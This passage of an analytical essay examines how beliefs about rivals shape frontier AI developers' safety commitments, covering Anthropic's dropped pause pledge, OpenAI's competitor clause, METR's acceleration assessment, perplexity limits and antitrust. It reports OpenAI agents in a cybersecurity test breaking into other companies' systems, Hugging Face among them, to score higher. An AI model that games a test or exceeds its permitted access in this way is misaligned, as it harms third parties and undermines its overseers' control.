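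Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. A footnote to the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic widened the exception, saying it might lower its precautions if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. If it lowered them, it would also press the US government to act.

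On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Semafor quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of the TIME article.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its existing protections against people using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons, but it now only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong precautions and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now begins with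 weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise because of a forecast about what its rivals would do, when by its own account none had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

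Anthropic also had reasons to revise its policy that did not depend on a rival being close. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive precautions or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argued that no one could currently achieve the highest levels of security. A company with no competitors might have wanted to revise such a policy for these reasons.

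Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also fault Anthropic for letting people believe that its old promise to pause was firmer than it was. But they came to view the change more favourably, because Anthropic also promised regular reports on its models' risks, and because they had never thought it likely to pause. If they were right that a pause was unlikely, dropping the promise affected Anthropic's reputation more than its conduct.

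### What a company must believe about its rivals

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its policy ten months before Anthropic's revision. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time.

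Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser condition. In the February 2025 version, the company recommended some precautions for the whole industry, since they would do society much less good if only one developer took them. It wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar.

Anthropic's 2026 policy lists situations in which it will do more:

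- If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

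The policies differ most in what happens when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing.

| Policy | Relevant belief about rivals | What the belief leads to | If the company cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | One is at or near a threshold without equivalent precautions | May lower its own precautions | Keeps its precautions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements | Keeps its requirements |
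| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others have not adopted similar measures | May not adopt some of its own | Unclear |
| Anthropic, 2026 | None will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it can argue that the risk is contained | No duty to delay |

OpenAI must establish that a rival is dangerous before it relaxes any safety commitment, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it establishes that its rivals are far behind or careful. Suppose Anthropic's managers think there is an 80 per cent chance that no competitor will build a highly capable model in the next six months. Few people would call that clear evidence that rivals are far behind, so Anthropic would have no duty to delay, even though it could probably wait six months without being overtaken.

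Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. It also writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which no longer requires its managers to be careful but still allows it.

OpenAI's condition is also easier to check, because anyone can test a model that a competitor has released, but only the competitor knows what it will "soon develop". But outsiders cannot see some of a competitor's safeguards, such as its security against theft.

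### Who decides, and what a false alarm would do

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. If their case depends heavily on a comparison with other developers' risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. In that case, Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its competitors' current and future models. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Neither company needs a regulator or competitor to agree with its view of the competition.

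Either company could wrongly conclude that a rival is close or careless. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to, but this will keep it from lowering its safety standards to a rival's level only if it judges that rival correctly.

Suppose two companies follow this rule, and both have safeguards worth 80 points out of 100. Company A underestimates B's safeguards by 10 points, so it thinks B is at 70 and cuts its own to 71. B makes the same mistake about A, thinks A is at 61, and cuts to 62. Each company believes it is still the more careful one, and B's cut seems to confirm what A suspected. If both had judged correctly, neither could have cut anything. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment might stop the cuts early, because B could reply that A was wrong about B's safeguards.

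If Anthropic's managers wrongly believed that a rival was close, the mistake would be harder to notice, because they would carry on as planned instead of delaying, and there might be no change for anyone to question. In the formal model described earlier, a leader that thinks its lead is half as long as it really is takes half as much care. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic could make a similar mistake while following all of its own rules.

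### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

This question could soon matter in practice. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. One way this happens is if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. If AI systems normally improve 9-fold in a year by some measure, they would improve 81-fold in a year at double the pace, because they would make two years of progress in that time.

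*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A document dated the day before said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

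If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, its promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to do the same. Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence, and it would probably be right to believe that OpenAI is close. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and then that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

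Concern about rivals has already limited what Anthropic discloses about safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

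That is a reasonable concern, since a competitor could copy a description of how to speed up research. But a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that embarrasses it. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that the factor was 1.97 and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

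### Asking someone else to slow the race

During 2026, senior people at the leading developers increasingly said that the industry should slow down but that no company could do it alone. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, not companies acting alone.

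In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, according to Fortune (2026). They argued that competitive pressure prevented any company or country from slowing down alone, according to The AI Daily Brief.

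On 6 September, Pachocki went further, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

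Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, paraphrases Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would hold back on its own from further scaling where necessary, but that international coordination was needed to enforce safety standards on everyone.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

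Later that month, Amodei published his own proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, whatever other companies did. Limits on the rate of progress would require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. Amodei argued that coordinated limits would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took the same position in its registration statement in October.

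Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition could make AI more dangerous, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A limit on everyone's progress could help the leader stay ahead. But Sam Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably, and Musk's SpaceX was well behind, so a wish to protect a lead cannot explain all the support. A company that is behind may, however, also like a rule that slows the leader.

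Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

In November, Amodei called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He argued that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, for example because job candidates ask for them. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company racing to the front to set a good example also makes its rivals race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field,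 and that a company can still set an example, though a less powerful one, when it isn't in the lead. On that point, Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, unless being first gives a company much more influence.

### Precautions taken with rivals close behind

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into other companies' systems to score higher. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the break-ins forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios later described the pause as covering parts of the company's frontier development.

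OpenAI paused although Anthropic was by then a very strong competitor, and it did not wait for anyone else to pause. The pause cannot have been ruinous, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September. But it followed an accident in OpenAI's own systems that harmed other companies. When a rival is close, a company may find it much easier to set aside a warning that something might go wrong next year than an accident that has already happened.

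Anthropic also committed to outside evaluators in September without waiting for its competitors. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if OpenAI's accident had happened to it. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by November.

The evaluators' job includes reporting incidents and checking whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, so they could embarrass Anthropic while its rivals faced no such scrutiny. But having evaluators does not require Anthropic to delay training or releasing a model, and a White House accord soon called for similar steps across the industry, so any disadvantage may not last.

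Both cases suggest that developers can take precautions even when rivals are close. They provide less evidence about whether developers would take expensive ones, such as delaying a flagship model for six months when nothing has yet gone wrong.

### Is competition the cause or the excuse?

Competition causes a company to weaken a safety commitment if the company would have kept the commitment had it believed its rivals were further away. It is an excuse if the company would have weakened the commitment anyway and blames competition because that is the most respectable explanation. Both can be partly true, and the company's executives may not know which reason mattered more.

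One way to test whether a company relaxed its safety commitments because of rivals is to see whether it restores them when its position improves. By mid-2026, Axios ranked Anthropic ahead of its rivals. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July, clarifying that it might pause even in situations the policy did not list and allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews, but it did not restore the promise to pause. This is only slight evidence that competition was an excuse, because Anthropic's lead was narrow and could have vanished within months. Keeping the weaker policy through a long and obvious lead would be stronger evidence.

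Support for rules that bind everyone is a better test. A company that is careless only because its competitors are should welcome a law that makes them all more careful, while one that uses competition as an excuse should find reasons to oppose it. Amodei's call for legislation fits the first description, and OpenAI's reported lobbying against audits fits the second. But a company could sincerely oppose a state law because it might not reach every competitor, or because the company prefers a single national law to many state ones. If a company blamed its rivals for its lower standards and then lobbied against a national law that covered them, that would be stronger evidence that it was using competition as an excuse.

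Karnofsky argued that the highest level of security is impossible for anyone. If he is right, the distance to the nearest rival cannot explain why Anthropic no longer promises it. Competition is a more plausible cause when a precaution is possible but slow, because the developer could fall behind its rivals while implementing it.

An experiment could isolate the effect of believing that a rival is close, but none of the laboratory studies described earlier gave players a precaution to skip. In a new experiment, teams could race to finish a product. Each safety test they skipped would save them a week but add 5 percentage points to the chance that the product fails and nobody is paid. The experimenters would tell some teams that their rival is one week behind and others that their rival is ten weeks behind. A third group would have no rival but would earn a bonus for finishing early.

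If teams with a close rival skipped more tests than teams with a distant one, the belief that a rival is close would be a cause. If teams with no rival skipped just as many, a desire to be paid sooner could explain the result. The players would be risking a few dollars instead of a company, so the experiment would be more reliable evidence of the effect's direction than of its size for a frontier developer.

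The best evidence about any particular decision would be the company's own dated records. Competition was probably a cause if managers changed a commitment after their estimate of how close rivals were had changed, but it was probably an excuse if they decided to weaken the commitment before asking staff to describe the competition. Anthropic has to publish some of this analysis when it relies on comparisons with competitors, but may redact it. A lawsuit could reveal the rest, as Musk's revealed the emails of OpenAI's founders.

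## Would better information about rivals slow the race?

Under its 2026 safety policy, Anthropic must delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. Better information about rivals could supply that evidence. It could also show that OpenAI is close to building one, in which case the policy requires no delay.

Whether a correction helps depends on the mistake. In the formal model described earlier, the risk falls when a leader learns that it is further ahead than it thought, and can rise when two teams both learn that the gap between them is smaller than they thought. A correction may also change nothing, as when the United States kept building missiles after its satellites had shown that the missile gap was imaginary.

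### Playing the rival

A company can try to improve its forecasts on its own through role-playing. Some employees act as a rival's managers and others as their own company's. The two groups respond to each other until they reach a decision, which the company uses as its forecast.

Kesten Green tested the method in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002). He gave people disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to predict what the parties had decided.

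| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students' unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role-playing | 158 | 64% |

Imagining a rival's position does not seem to be enough to predict its decisions. In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong asked people working alone to think through each party's position in nine conflicts and then predict its decision. Novices were right 33 per cent of the time and more experienced participants 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60 per cent of the time, probably because a decision often follows several rounds of offers and replies, which are hard for one person to imagine.

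Role-playing is meant to make people consider how rivals will react, which only 6 per cent of managers mentioned in studies by Montgomery and colleagues. It might have improved the forecast in Denise Dresser's April 2026 memo, which said that Anthropic was short of computing power. A team playing Anthropic would have had to find more, perhaps from a competitor with spare chips.

But Green's players worked from accurate descriptions of each party, whereas an AI company would have to base the descriptions on its own beliefs about its rivals. If OpenAI's managers had thought in 2025 that coding was a niche, their staff would probably have played Anthropic as content with a niche. The same few researchers also ran most of the tests.

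Role-playing informs only the company that does it, and that company may use a better forecast to compete harder. If it correctly predicts that a rival will launch in March, it may launch in February.

### Looking for the missing competitor

Role-playing cannot help with a rival that nobody thought to include. A company could assign someone to look for competitors it has overlooked, for example by searching for organisations with the chips and researchers needed to compete. No controlled study seems to have tested whether this helps companies predict who will enter their market.

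An older experiment suggests why someone needs to have the job. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including a branch for "all other problems". People attributed about 8 per cent of failures to that branch. For a second group, the researchers removed several of the other branches, which should have raised the figure to about 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics also overlooked what was missing. An executive who sees a list of five competitors may be just as slow to consider who is missing from it.

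An employee who already thinks the list is wrong would probably do the job better than one assigned to argue against it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that someone who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated better thinking than someone told to argue the opposite case. Such employees may exist, since Jack Clark of Anthropic was writing about DeepSeek months before investors panicked.

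This remedy, too, informs only one company. It corrects false negatives but creates more false positives, and it could backfire if executives treat every name their scout brings as another reason to hurry.

### A limit that everyone has agreed to

The next remedy is meant to change what developers believe about each other's plans. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

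At present, a developer that wants to slow down has to guess whether its rivals will do the same. In the earlier RAND example, where acceleration is very dangerous for both sides, a country does better to hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is below 36 per cent. An agreed limit could lower that estimate without revealing how strong the rival is.

Information about rivals would have to be credible to slow the race. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) says that stopping the creation of superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even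 this might fail. A limit would be less restrictive than a complete stop, but someone would still have to check that laboratories kept to it.

A limit that nobody verifies could be worse than no limit. If a competitor cheated, a company that trusted the limit would slow down alone. A company that distrusted it might race in secret, which would give it a new reason to hide its progress.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

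Any limit needs a measure. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

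A model that assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens has a perplexity of 4, as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would mean that perplexity could not fall below some minimum.

Pachocki published OpenAI's results for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, although he acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

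This kind of disclosure corrects the mistake of judging a laboratory by its released models, and it informs everyone at once. It seems to have prompted another on 4 December, when Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was responding in kind.

The two curves still do not show who is ahead, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which Anthropic presumably cannot use. A reader at Anthropic therefore learned that OpenAI was speeding up, but not how far ahead or behind it was, which is alarming but not very useful. A common test would show the gap, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could create one fairly easily.

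Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, partly because loss doesn't reflect much of what makes a model capable. Laboratories measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which trains the model to do things such as solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

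Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a given perplexity rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open-weight models, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would hold, especially once a limit had made reinforcement learning the main way to improve.

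A developer could also game the measure. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite. Other tricks would be harder to spot. Suppose a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/2, so its perplexity is 2. If its developer trains it to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion, its perplexity rises to about 2.44, although it predicts the other 99 as well as before. Larsen and colleagues conclude that auditors would have to examine the training methods and data.

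Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers at a company that has reached the limit can keep discovering better training methods and save them for later. If the limit has held for six months, a company that breaks it could quickly make up much of that time, and its competitors know this. Someone could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, but would strengthen it by also restricting research on training methods.

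Pachocki himself listed the neglect of progress outside pretraining as a difficulty, so he and Kaplan disagree mainly about whether an incomplete limit is worth having. Laboratories that have all reached the same perplexity limit will appear to their rivals to be tied, and none will know what the others have added through reinforcement learning. In the formal models, when a small lead is nearly sure to win, a race is most dangerous if the teams believe it is close.

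### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can examine what a developer would never show a competitor. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

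The estimate relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration was clear when unreleased models were included, so a rival relying on Anthropic's releases might have missed it.

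Anthropic's public risk report of August, which METR thought understated the acceleration, would not have corrected such a rival's mistake. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

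Anthropic redacted much of the evidence to avoid helping competitors, but METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

In principle, this separates information about how Anthropic speeds up its research, which competitors can use to speed up their own, from the news that it has sped up, which only changes what they believe. The redactions protect against copying but don't reduce alarm, and may increase it. Competitors who can't see the evidence have to choose for themselves between the figures of 1.3 and 3, and nervous executives will plan for 3.

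The caveats also get dropped as the news spreads. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives METR's estimate as "around twice as quickly", with no range. Mowshowitz writes that the findings persuaded many people that very powerful AI would arrive sooner. Their new beliefs may well be more accurate, but hardly anyone will feel less pressure after concluding that a competitor is moving faster than expected.

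No public evidence shows that any developer sped up because of METR's findings about Anthropic. METR also did not publish a comparable study of OpenAI or Google. If it studied every leading developer in the same way, a company could at least tell whether Anthropic's acceleration was unusual.

### Auditors for six companies

Something closer to that may be coming. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they have those standards to audit against.

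The mistake such auditors can best correct is a false belief that a rival is careless. Under OpenAI's policy, such a belief could justify relaxing its own precautions. An auditor could remove that justification by confirming that the rival's safeguards were sound. But an audit can't change competitors' opinions if only the audited company sees it, and an audit that finds poor safeguards could give competitors an excuse to relax their own. The list also includes no Chinese developer.

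Auditors could in theory also report how close rivals are. Suppose one firm audited all six companies and told the leader, in confidence, whether anyone else was within six months of its best model. A "no" would let the leader delay safely, but a "yes" might make it hurry, so the auditor might decide to report only when the answer was no. The leader would soon learn to take silence as a yes, so to avoid giving alarming news, the auditor would have to withhold the reassuring news too.

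### May competitors agree to slow down?

American antitrust law restricts what competitors may tell each other and agree on. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

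The theory has some basis. Companies that agree to hold back better products deprive their customers of them, much as a cartel does when it limits output. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held that competitors could not justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

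But the subscribers have to show an agreement. Companies may reach the same view independently, and American law generally protects people who ask the government for new rules, even rules that would restrict competition. Much of what the executives said in public was such a request. A common limit on perplexity is legally riskier because it would be a direct commitment about products. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that laboratories could use "individually", a word that may have been chosen carefully.

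Even a weak lawsuit can discourage useful conversations. If lawyers tell executives not to discuss safety with competitors, each company will keep judging the others by leaks, product launches and court documents.

Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would legalize some agreements that are now illegal, whereas guidance would only clarify what companies may already do. Leading companies could abuse an exemption, for instance by agreeing on limits that suited them and kept newcomers out.

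The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a precedent for guidance in 2014, when they announced that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks without much antitrust risk if they did it properly. A warning about how an AI agent escaped its test environment looks similar to that kind of information. Such a warning might correct a developer's belief that this kind of accident could happen only to a careless rival.

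Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when AI developers tell each other how fast they are improving or when they will release their next models, because competitors could use this information to coordinate launches or prices. Unfortunately, a developer would need the same information to work out how far ahead it is.

Passing the figures through a third party helps only to a limited extent. Until 2023, government guidance for the health industry, also followed in other industries, treated some data exchanges as safe if an outsider collected the figures, they were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any statistic. Frontier developers would struggle to meet the last condition because so few of them account for most of the business. The delay would also be a problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed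 models when Moonshot published its weights, so a figure three months old could completely miss a rival closing in.
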